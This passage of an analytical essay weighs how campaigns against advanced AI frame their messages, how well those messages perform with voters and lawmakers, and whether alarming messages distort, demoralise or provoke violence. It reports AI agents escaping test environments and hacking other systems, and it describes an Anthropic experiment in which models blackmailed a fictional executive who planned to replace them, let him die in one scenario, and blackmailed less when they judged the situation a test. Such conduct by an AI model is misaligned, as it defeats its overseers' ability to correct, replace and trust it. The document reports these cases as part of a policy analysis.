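An average can also hide a committed minority. For example, 40 people in 100 might choose a message about jobs as the best, and 10 might choose one about extinction. If one in 20 of the first group and half of the second would join a campaign, the jobs message would bring in two members and the extinction message five. The real proportions may be very different, but PauseAI's French chapter covers its own costs with about a hundred members, so a message can matter a lot to an organisation even if most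 people dislike it.

A worry can rank last even when people would rate it almost the same as several others. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study in which people rated 16 worries about AI instead of ranking them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, but most of the others got similar ratings, so a ranking would have put one of them last despite the small differences.

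Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. It scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. A single poorly scoring message could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they tested only a few of the possible messages, but still conclude that extinction is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", a stronger claim than a relative score can support.

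People who advocate the winning approach wrote the messages for both themes. The result may still be right, but it's easy to write a weaker message for a theme you expect to fail. A fairer test would have ControlAI write the extinction messages and Seismic write the ones about jobs.

The largest problem is that respondents only said what would move them to act, without having to do anything. Seismic's own focus groups give a reason to doubt their answers about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

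### A British trial with a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure actions as well as intentions. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act. The organisation planned to have different people read about different harms, then test whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign group. This design avoids the main weakness of MaxDiff, because nobody has to choose between harms.

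*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index probably scales the top score to 100, so the 14 is not evidence that 14% of readers would act.

Extinction did badly again, in another country and with another method, so Seismic's choice of messages is much less likely to be the reason. The other themes ranked less consistently. Jobs came first in the American test but well below the top in the British one, which included an environmental theme that the American test lacked. Children did well in the American test, but the British index didn't score them separately.

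By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is an impressive share, although people who have just read about AI for a study are unusually attentive. The figure combines all participants, so we can't tell from it whether those who read about extinction signed less often than those who read about the environment.

### A real incident

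The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which parts they like.

The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

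Then more details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had left its test environment and broken into other systems. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. The argument that worked went in this order:

1. AI already causes problems with jobs, data centres, children, privacy and a loss of human contact and dignity.
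2. A model has already escaped from its developers' test environment.
3. In future, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI could become a threat to humans by itself.
4. The companies aren't taking safety seriously enough, so the government should adopt specific rules, such as official tests, compulsory reports of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

This is good news for some of Seismic's critics, because the script keeps the threat to humanity, though not in the opening, and people accepted it. But Engagious assumed from the start that a script should begin with present problems, and it reports no version that began with the escape or with extinction, so we don't know whether the order mattered.

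Besides the incident, the second script added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so. Participants responded by naming films and television shows, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Terminator*. These references seem to have helped people understand the danger, perhaps because they came up together with a real incident, though Seismic's researchers worry that such films make the danger seem unreal.

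Focus groups are also small, usually around ten people each, so a few talkative or unusual members can change the result. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. Focus groups are better for learning why an argument fails than for estimating how many people it would convince.

Still, the failure of the executives' warnings is a useful finding for campaigners who rely on authority, such as ControlAI, whose website opens with what "top experts" say. Conservatives may have distrusted these three men in particular because they all sell AI. A scientist with nothing to sell, or someone who resigns, might do better. But people can respond to an event without trusting whoever predicted it.

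Participants in the first round supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals liked the rules but expected companies to ignore them or governments to enforce them badly. A campaigner who only wants tests and incident reports may therefore not need to mention extinction. Engagious didn't test a ban on superintelligence, and people would probably want a much stronger reason to support one.

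*UK Compass*, a 2026 British study, used dial tests on five policy messages and found that the strongest named who was responsible and what should happen next. Hopeful messages that held nobody accountable lost their appeal once people had thought about them. Whether a message is about jobs or extinction may matter less than whether it ends with an action people can take.

### What people actually did

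The most careful measurements of action come from an experiment on other causes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and clicked the button to sign. The paper's two studies had 14,779 participants in total.

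Participants chatted for about seven minutes on average. Compared with people who had talked to an AI about something neutral, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

The second study compared eight ways of persuading people. A chatbot that filled the conversation with facts about the issue raised support for the petition more than almost any other version did, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could combine every technique raised it by 23.7.

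Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions that changed the most minds also got the most signatures. This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because the first study compared only 15 versions. Its correlation of 0.05 between the two effects is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to +0.5.

A more useful finding, though from an exploratory analysis, is that the conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures mostly came from people who already supported it. So there may be no single best message. A campaigner who wants sceptics to take extinction seriously needs good arguments, while one who wants worried people to write to a politician may do better with a link and a specific request.

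One of the eight petitions was about nuclear weapons, and the effects were fairly consistent across all eight. This is slight evidence against the idea that people won't act on a subject that reminds them of mass death, although a chatbot can ask someone to support disarmament without dwelling on death. None of the petitions was about AI, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

Popularity online is a poor guide to action. Stefan Leach of Lancaster University and his colleagues analysed more than 1.2 million posts on X that linked to nearly 25,000 petitions, Neuroscience News reported. Posts that expressed moral outrage got more likes and reposts, but their petitions didn't get more signatures. Petitions shared in posts that appealed to helping others or to a shared group identity got more signatures, even though fewer people engaged with those posts. These are correlations,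 and petitions shared with outrage may differ from others in many ways. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that millions of people who saw Jacob Coxon's resignation thread acted on it.

LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field experiment that tested Extinction Rebellion's adverts on more than 350,000 Facebook users and measured what they clicked. Pictures of climate damage drew more clicks than pictures of protests or of diverse groups of people, and did best with text that urged people to act. Campaigners against superintelligence have no photographs of the disaster they fear, which may be another reason why the escaped model impressed Engagious's participants so much.

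Searching Google is also a form of action, though a minimal one. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous open letters and rose in late August 2025, when a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot was widely reported. People may have searched because they could imagine such a harm in their own family, or simply because they saw more news about regulation that month.

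#### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have mobilised far more visibly than opponents of superintelligence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states, more than double the number at the start of 2026. It compares PauseAI's London march that February, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that got over 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data centre.

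That comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition. The Statement on Superintelligence, which can be fairly compared with other petitions, got more than 100,000 signatures. It had famous supporters and a worldwide audience, but it shows that a warning about superintelligence can get people to sign.

The people in Pennsylvania were trying to stop one project in one place and could reasonably hope to win, an advantage that has little to do with how frightening their message was. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network similarly told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", more than to persuade them that superintelligence is bad. Someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone may still see no connection between an international treaty and anything they could do themselves.

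### Do other recruits come round to extinction?

Campaigning on nearer harms helps to prevent extinction only if the people it attracts, or the rules it brings about, end up addressing that risk. One former PauseAI organiser used to think that people who wanted a pause for any reason would come to worry about extinction, just as some vegans give up meat for the sake of the environment and later come to care about animals.

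After about a year, an organiser at PauseAI gave up the idea of recruiting people on grounds other than extinction, which had been harder than expected. The administrators of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright didn't get much attention either. The organiser now thinks extinction should be prominent in everything the group does. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, the signs, the speeches and even a comic sketch presented extinction as a major reason to care.

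This experience is useful, but it's about getting people to join. The artists never did, so it can't show what would have happened to their views afterwards. PauseAI Australia seems to have had more success, if its founding director is right that about half of those who join are mostly interested in something else. Nobody seems to have followed such recruits for a year or two to see whether their reasons changed.

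Some nearer harms probably lead people to worry about extinction more naturally than others. A reader of Transformer objected to the idea that loss of control is an extension of job losses, because loss of control involves an AI acting against the people who oversee it. A person who loses a job to an obedient machine learns nothing about whether machines will stay obedient, and might be satisfied with compensation. A high electricity bill has even less to do with control. But a parent whose child has had a disturbing conversation with a chatbot may ask why the company couldn't prevent it. The answer is that developers can't reliably control what these systems do, which is also what worries campaigners who fear extinction.

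*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a founder, argues that narrow concerns can grow into rules for the most advanced AI, but concedes that this is unproven. One reader liked the strategy because they would join a movement about the harms AI does now, but not one that was only about extinction, since they think the arguments for extinction risk are wrong. That should worry campaigners who hope to convert people, because this reader has already heard those arguments and rejected them. They might be a reliable ally on child safety for years and never support a ban on superintelligence, and they might leave if every placard mentioned extinction.

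Campaigners who prefer plain talk also worry about trust. Someone who privately thinks everyone may die, but talks about electricity bills because that polls better, will be tempted to exaggerate the bills. If people notice, they have less reason to believe that person about extinction. Campaigners can avoid this problem by starting with a real harm and describing it accurately, or by being open about their main concern, as Sherman is.

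People seem to notice when campaigns exaggerate. When Engagious tested the claim that AI makes people dumber, it didn't persuade participants, because those who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. They were just as unimpressed by an opposing script that promised miraculous improvements in health, food production and the economy. Most people know a good deal about their own work, children and bills, so a campaigner who exaggerates harms in these areas is more likely to get caught than one who exaggerates a danger nobody has seen.

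## Whether campaigns change what politicians do

Politicians who want to be re-elected pay most attention to the issues that decide votes, and very few people vote based on AI. In a June 2026 poll by the American magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters expected extinction from AI, but only 6% of the 3,008 respondents put AI among their top two issues.

Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, reports that 25% of voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI that highly. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in 18 ranked AI that highly. Rounding could account for the difference, so expecting extinction seems to make voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority. For campaigners this is worse than the 6%, because it suggests convincing more people of the risk might not make AI matter more at elections.

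Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in his poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI has affected most. He compares this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion. Ending it was always unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If opinion on AI works the same way, it could change very fast after a disaster, but too late to help people trying to prevent one.

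The same gap existed earlier and in other countries. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. The low Google search figures for "AI extinction", and for "AI regulation" before August 2025, also suggest that AI was a low priority. But search charts usually show interest relative to its peak, not the number of searches, so a figure near zero could still represent many people.

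Coxon's thread and the other warnings of September 2026 may have raised AI's ranking, but they didn't bring it near the top. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey from three weeks after the thread, found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote and 68% said the same of healthcare. *国际观察丨美国中期选举* (Huang, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that AI came 11th of 16 issues in a recent Pew poll, apparently the same one. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in a Gallup poll at the end of October. Comparing these polls can't establish how much AI's ranking rose, because Pew let people call any number of issues very important, while The Argument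 allowed only two.

Voters had much clearer views on data centres. In Pew's survey, 61% disliked elected officials who support building them nearby, and 8% liked such officials. A politician can therefore lose support over a local data centre even if AI is nobody's top issue.

### Pressure on lawmakers

ControlAI tries to win over lawmakers without waiting for voters to care. Its staff brief lawmakers in person and then ask for their public support, starting with an easy request. More than 100 British lawmakers have joined its campaign, according to a funding appeal on Manifund by a video maker who was PauseAI's communications director. He takes this as proof that people in AI safety have greatly overestimated how hard politicians are to persuade. He had a financial interest in that conclusion because he was asking for a year's salary to make videos on the same theme.

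ControlAI's staff have reported more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, which would make about one supporter for every three meetings, although some were probably repeat visits or in other countries. That is a good result for a cause most of the lawmakers hadn't heard of. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting are likely to be more open to the message than those who don't reply, and joining a campaign doesn't commit them to voting a particular way. The 100 supporters are also far from a majority, since the House of Commons alone has 650 members. A better measure would be how many supporters have since done something harder, such as questioning a minister, proposing an amendment or defying their party to vote for a ban.

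PauseAI's organisers think briefings are not enough, because a lawmaker can believe the warning and still hear nothing about it from voters. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them in Brussels. Da Rui and Fournes give two slightly different versions of what happened. In their summary, they write that a member "could not act without public support", but in the body of the text they write that Bricmont asked for more of it. The second version supports PauseAI's argument less, because a politician who asks for public support may still be willing to act without it. It is also easy for a politician at an activists' event to agree with them and ask for public support, whatever the real reasons for not acting.

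Da Rui and Fournes borrow the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that politicians take a movement seriously when its members seem respectable, united, numerous and committed. Da Rui and Fournes therefore don't mind if constituents' letters are clumsy, because the letters still show that people cared enough to find out whom to write to and think about what to say, and will remember the issue at the next election.

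This raises doubts about PauseAI's tool for emailing a politician in under a minute. The tool increases the number of emails, but it makes each one weaker evidence of commitment because sending it takes so little effort. A legislator's office that receives 1,000 similar emails may reasonably pay more attention to 20 people who ask for an appointment.

### Congress after Coxon's thread

Coxon's thread quickly brought the warning to politicians in the United States and Britain. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Lichtenberg reported. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multi-country treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. If ControlAI had already briefed the two British politicians, it may deserve some of the credit for how quickly they made these proposals.

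Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, soon called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

Several of these responses had begun before Coxon posted anything:

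- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence the week before, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, already had a bill that would make developers build in a "kill switch", so that a human could always shut a system down.
- Two days after the thread, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. They had presumably been working on it for some time.
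- In August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. They also called for hearings, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The thread probably did more to revive old proposals than to create new ones. It may not have increased the number of worried lawmakers by much, since 51 had signed the August letters and "dozens" spoke up in September. The bigger change was that some Republicans joined in and people now talked about extinction as well as hacking.

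A week after the thread, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists this among several bipartisan efforts. Another was a new caucus on AI, whose founders want to start work on federal rules, but it focuses on small businesses rather than the risk of human extinction.

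Congressional leaders did very little. The House had four days left in session before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned no broad AI bill, though he scheduled a narrow one on data centres. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor. President Trump said the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a hoax.

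According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators from both parties told the Associated Press that nothing would pass soon. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". A thread with more than 100 million views apparently didn't alarm Congress enough to make it act.

The senior Democrat on one House committee wasn't convinced either, and told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The Democrat still supported a select committee on AI, because it would save their staff from having to learn about the subject. Support for a proposal is therefore poor evidence that a politician believes the warning behind it.

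PauseAI's theory fits these events fairly well. Da Rui and Fournes had argued that a sudden crisis creates a brief opportunity for political change, and that only a movement that already exists can use it. Such an opportunity came in September, but Republican leaders sent the House home. They might have ignored a larger movement too, though. The proposals that benefited most were also the ones with a bill ready, and drafting bills is mostly the job of policy organisations and legislators' staff.

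### The midterms and the bills that followed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The next morning, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argued that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But he thought the result made a strong AI law much more likely, because Democrats had repeatedly called AI a priority and, with as many as 56 Senate seats, would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He expected a law with tough standards and compulsory tests in the first few months of 2027, though the president would still have to sign it.

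The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gave AI more credit for the result, attributing the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters can call many things a major factor, which may explain how this fits with the ranking of 11th out of 16. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it would have counted voters who cared only about a data centre being built near them.

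Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Democrats in more than 130 races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also names opposition to data centres as the force that shaped key races. Voters and candidates could take these positions without having an opinion about superintelligence.

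Political spending makes the effect of public campaigns harder to judge. By Gage's count, super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $27.9 million behind the industry's side and $44.4 million behind AI safety and populist opposition to AI companies. Huang cites more than $185 million from AI giants, so which side spent more depends on what one counts. Some of the safety money also came from the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to the campaign group Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

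Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. If each candidate had an even chance of losing anyway, the chance of all 11 losing would be about 1 in 2,000. If they were mostly Republicans, each with a 90% chance of losing in such a bad year for their party, it would be almost one in three. Even so, lawmakers may respond to the record without doing this calculation. Hashim thinks they will now be less afraid of the industry's money, because the industry's main group lost the only competitive race it entered.

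By 4 December Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can limit how fast AI capabilities grow |
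| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of these and the only one with a Republican backer. It would let a federal testing centre limit the growth of AI capabilities and require companies to keep people meaningfully in charge. In effect, the centre could forbid research in which AI improves AI with no human involved, which many campaigners see as the likeliest route to superintelligence. But most of the measures would take 18 months to take effect, and many of the warnings are about the next few years.

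Hashim describes this as vague statements turning into concrete text, and he is right that it is a big change from September. But introducing a bill is easier than passing a law, since members of a party about to take power can introduce whatever they like.

The Trump administration has done more than the president's posts suggest, and counting bills alone misses some of it. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would mostly put into law the approval process the administration already uses, and a White House body called the SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

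Counting hearings can instead overstate how much attention lawmakers pay to extinction risk. In the first week of December, lawmakers of both parties in the House and Senate asked the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, whether its chips had been diverted to China. That question has little to do with extinction.

### Other possible causes

Advocacy groups spent these months asking for new laws, and politicians wrote some, but at least four other things could have led politicians to do so. Voters were angry about data centres, AI agents had escaped and hacked other companies, people inside the industry were issuing warnings, and companies were lobbying.

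One way to compare these causes is to look at what politicians wrote. A politician responding to anger about electricity bills will mostly regulate power and planning. One alarmed by escaped agents will want tests and incident reports. Politicians have little reason to limit how fast AI capabilities grow unless they worry about losing control of much more powerful systems.

On this test, data centres explain the one bill that Johnson scheduled in September, the ballot measures and many of the adverts. The escaped agents explain much of the interest in evaluations. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that these incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Neither data centres nor the escaped agents explain the SAFE AI Act's limits on capabilities very well. Those limits are closer to what 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for in July, and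 to the industry slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for in September.

The campaign groups' main demand, a ban on superintelligence, appears in the bill by Sanders and Casar but not in Hashim and colleagues' account of the three December bills. The Sanders and Casar bill is probably the best candidate for an effect of campaigning, because it matches what the groups had spent a year asking for and can't have been a response to Coxon. In a Data for Progress poll, 68% of likely voters supported the bill, as did 63% of Republicans. The firm published the results the day after the thread, so most of the interviews must have taken place before it.

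Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and campaigners choose their arguments to suit the moment. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute and consumer and family groups also signed it. The letter warns of "plausibly existential risks", but it bases its case on the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. If a senator acted on that letter, the incidents, the whistleblowers and the campaigners would all have contributed.

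The causes can also combine over time. William Lawrence became the Democratic candidate for a House seat in Michigan in August, partly by appealing to fears about data centres. In September he cited the whistleblowers' warnings and called for a pause on both data centres and new AI models.

Insiders probably have the strongest claim to have changed the tone of the debate. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that top Democrats called for restrictions again in late November, this time after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies. That was the second time in three months that lawmakers had reacted publicly to people who work on the technology. The companies' leaders have also made it less risky for politicians to act. Greg Landsman, a House Democrat, called regulation "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted it.

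The leaders may have had other motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money so fast that they might want a slowdown for financial reasons. If so, lawmakers may have mistaken a business interest for a warning. But a company can benefit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed. Coxon also gave up shares to speak.

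Companies also spend far more on lobbying than campaigners can afford. In one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Together that is about 16 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. The companies lobby on many subjects and often disagree with each other, so the total doesn't measure opposition to safety laws. But a bill that survives this lobbying probably suits at least one large company, regardless of what campaigners did.

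### What would isolate a campaign's effect

The clearest evidence would come from a randomized experiment. ControlAI could list 200 legislators it has never contacted, offer briefings to a randomly chosen half now and to the rest in six months, and count how many in each half publicly support the campaign before the second round of invitations. The count should include legislators who refuse to meet, since otherwise it would compare legislators curious enough to accept a briefing with legislators in general.

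Suppose 20 of the 100 lawmakers who got an invitation supported the campaign, compared with 5 of the 100 who had to wait. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. An effect on harder acts, such as voting for a ban, would be more difficult to detect. If one lawmaker in one group and three in the other voted for a ban, the difference could easily be luck. Lawmakers also talk to each other, so some of those waiting would hear the argument second-hand, and the experiment would understate the effect.

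Similar experiments could test pressure from voters. PauseAI could choose constituencies at random for its email campaigns and see whether their members raise the subject more often than other members do. It could also compare emails with visits to learn whether the one-minute tool is worth using. To measure salience, a pollster could ask voters their top issues before and after a group advertised in some randomly chosen towns.

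Researchers could still rule out some explanations, even though nobody can assign a resignation like Coxon's at random. If anger about data centres made Congress receptive, members with a disputed project in their district should have responded more strongly than other members. If the incidents mattered more, statements about losing control of AI should have increased in July and August, before the thread. Researchers could check both fairly easily, because the official record of Congress gives the date of every speech and bill.

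Bills may be easier to trace to their sources than speeches, because congressional staff usually know who sent them a clause and when. If researchers interviewed staff while they still remember, the researchers could find out whether the SAFE AI Act's limits on capabilities came from an advocacy group, a company or a lawmaker's own office.

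## Whether short messages mislead or cause harm

A campaign can win over voters and lawmakers and still do damage along the way. Critics say that short warnings about extinction distort the evidence, leave people feeling hopeless, encourage violence and turn AI into a party issue. (They also say such talk distracts people from present harms, but survey experiments have mostly not found that.)

### Distortion

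Drew Spartz rescued a video about an Anthropic experiment by changing "blackmail" to "murder" in its title. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he based the new title on a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper.

In the experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers put language models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most models then threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and the lowest rate that Fortune (2025) listed was 79%, for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and let the executive die, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived" and didn't think anyone would currently set up a model that way.

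"Murder" is a fair word for what the models did within the story, since a person who cancelled a call for help to keep their job could expect a murder charge. But the executive was fictional, and someone who sees only the title may well think a chatbot has killed a real person.

The rates also depended heavily on the set-up. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. This makes the finding more worrying in one way, because the model behaved worse when it treated the stakes as real. Because the rates varied so much, no single percentage describes how often "AI" would blackmail.

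Spartz could explain all of this in the video, but many more people see the title than watch the video. If one in 20 displays of the title leads to a view, 10 million views imply 200 million displays, and in 190 million of those, people saw the title without watching the video.

Titles can become more alarming without anyone intending to mislead. If creators try several and keep whichever gets the most clicks, they will end up with the alarming ones. Spartz told his story to the creators at the Frame Fellowship as an example of good framing, so others may copy him. He has since moved towards fictional accounts of AI takeovers because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

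Short posts most often leave out how likely something is, under what conditions it would happen, and who disagrees. ControlAI's line that "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" leaves out all three. It also changes the claim it seems to be based on, the 2023 statement, which is about priorities. People can think two dangers both deserve priority without thinking they are equally large. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is better because it states a condition, but it omits the book's further condition that the builders use something like present methods.

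Careful wording can make a short message less misleading. "Half of AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% or more" fits in any post and follows from the median in the 2023 survey. It still leaves out that the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as human extinction, and that many researchers didn't answer it. But readers can see from it that the risk is a probability and that the other half gave lower numbers.

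Cal Newport, who is scornful of extinction talk, has also used a misleading headline. It accused Anthropic of having threatened to kill billions of people, which is at least as misleading as "murder". That doesn't excuse Spartz, but it suggests that competition for attention explains more of the problem than the campaigners' cause does.

### Despair and avoidance

Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation think many people may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. They rely on terror management theory and cite a 2024 advertising study in which reminders of death made people resist change. But psychologists have tested frightening messages directly for decades, mostly in health campaigns, with more encouraging results.

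In a model that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people who hear a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If they think not, they ignore it. If they think it could, they consider whether they can do anything effective about it. They try to reduce the danger if they see an effective action, but otherwise they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that someone is exaggerating.

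In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who got one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message included something people could do, and when it asked for a single act instead of a lasting habit. The researchers found no conditions under which these messages backfired.

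In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had used stricter criteria, counting only experiments that varied both the threat and the available action and measured what people did. Very few qualified. In those experiments, a stronger threat helped only when people felt able to do something effective. Psychologists therefore disagree about whether a frightening message that offers no action is useless or just less effective, but they mostly agree that campaigners should offer an action.

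It's harder to offer people an effective response to the threat from AI. Smokers can make themselves safer by quitting, whatever other smokers do, but nobody can make themselves safer from superintelligence by changing their own behaviour. A campaigner can only offer them a small part in a political effort that may fail. With PauseAI's one-minute email tool, people can see that they are able to act, but they may still doubt that it will help. One of ControlAI's sponsored videos had the title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title is silly and greatly exaggerates what a viewer can achieve, but it does promise something to do, unlike most warnings about extinction.

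Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person's actions hardly affect the outcome there either. In British research from 2009, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening images made climate change seem important but also made people feel less able to do anything about it. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment that tested 11 approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomiest text increased information sharing the most, by about 12%. But participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, and those who had read the gloomy text did less of it. Several other approaches also reduced tree planting, so some people may have been tired after reading.

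If this carries over to AI, frightening posts will spread well but prompt little action, which is roughly what campaigners complain about. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing people the same extinction warning with or without a specific, believable thing to do. Few of these studies look for lasting distress, so someone who signs a petition and then lies awake for a month can count as a success.

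### Violence

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) gave this account of the morning of 10 April 2026. At about 3:37 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco houses owned by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to the top of a gate. At about 5:00 a.m., he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found him carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

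He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that she said at a hearing on 8 July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now getting treatment, and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. At that point no court had tested the evidence against him.

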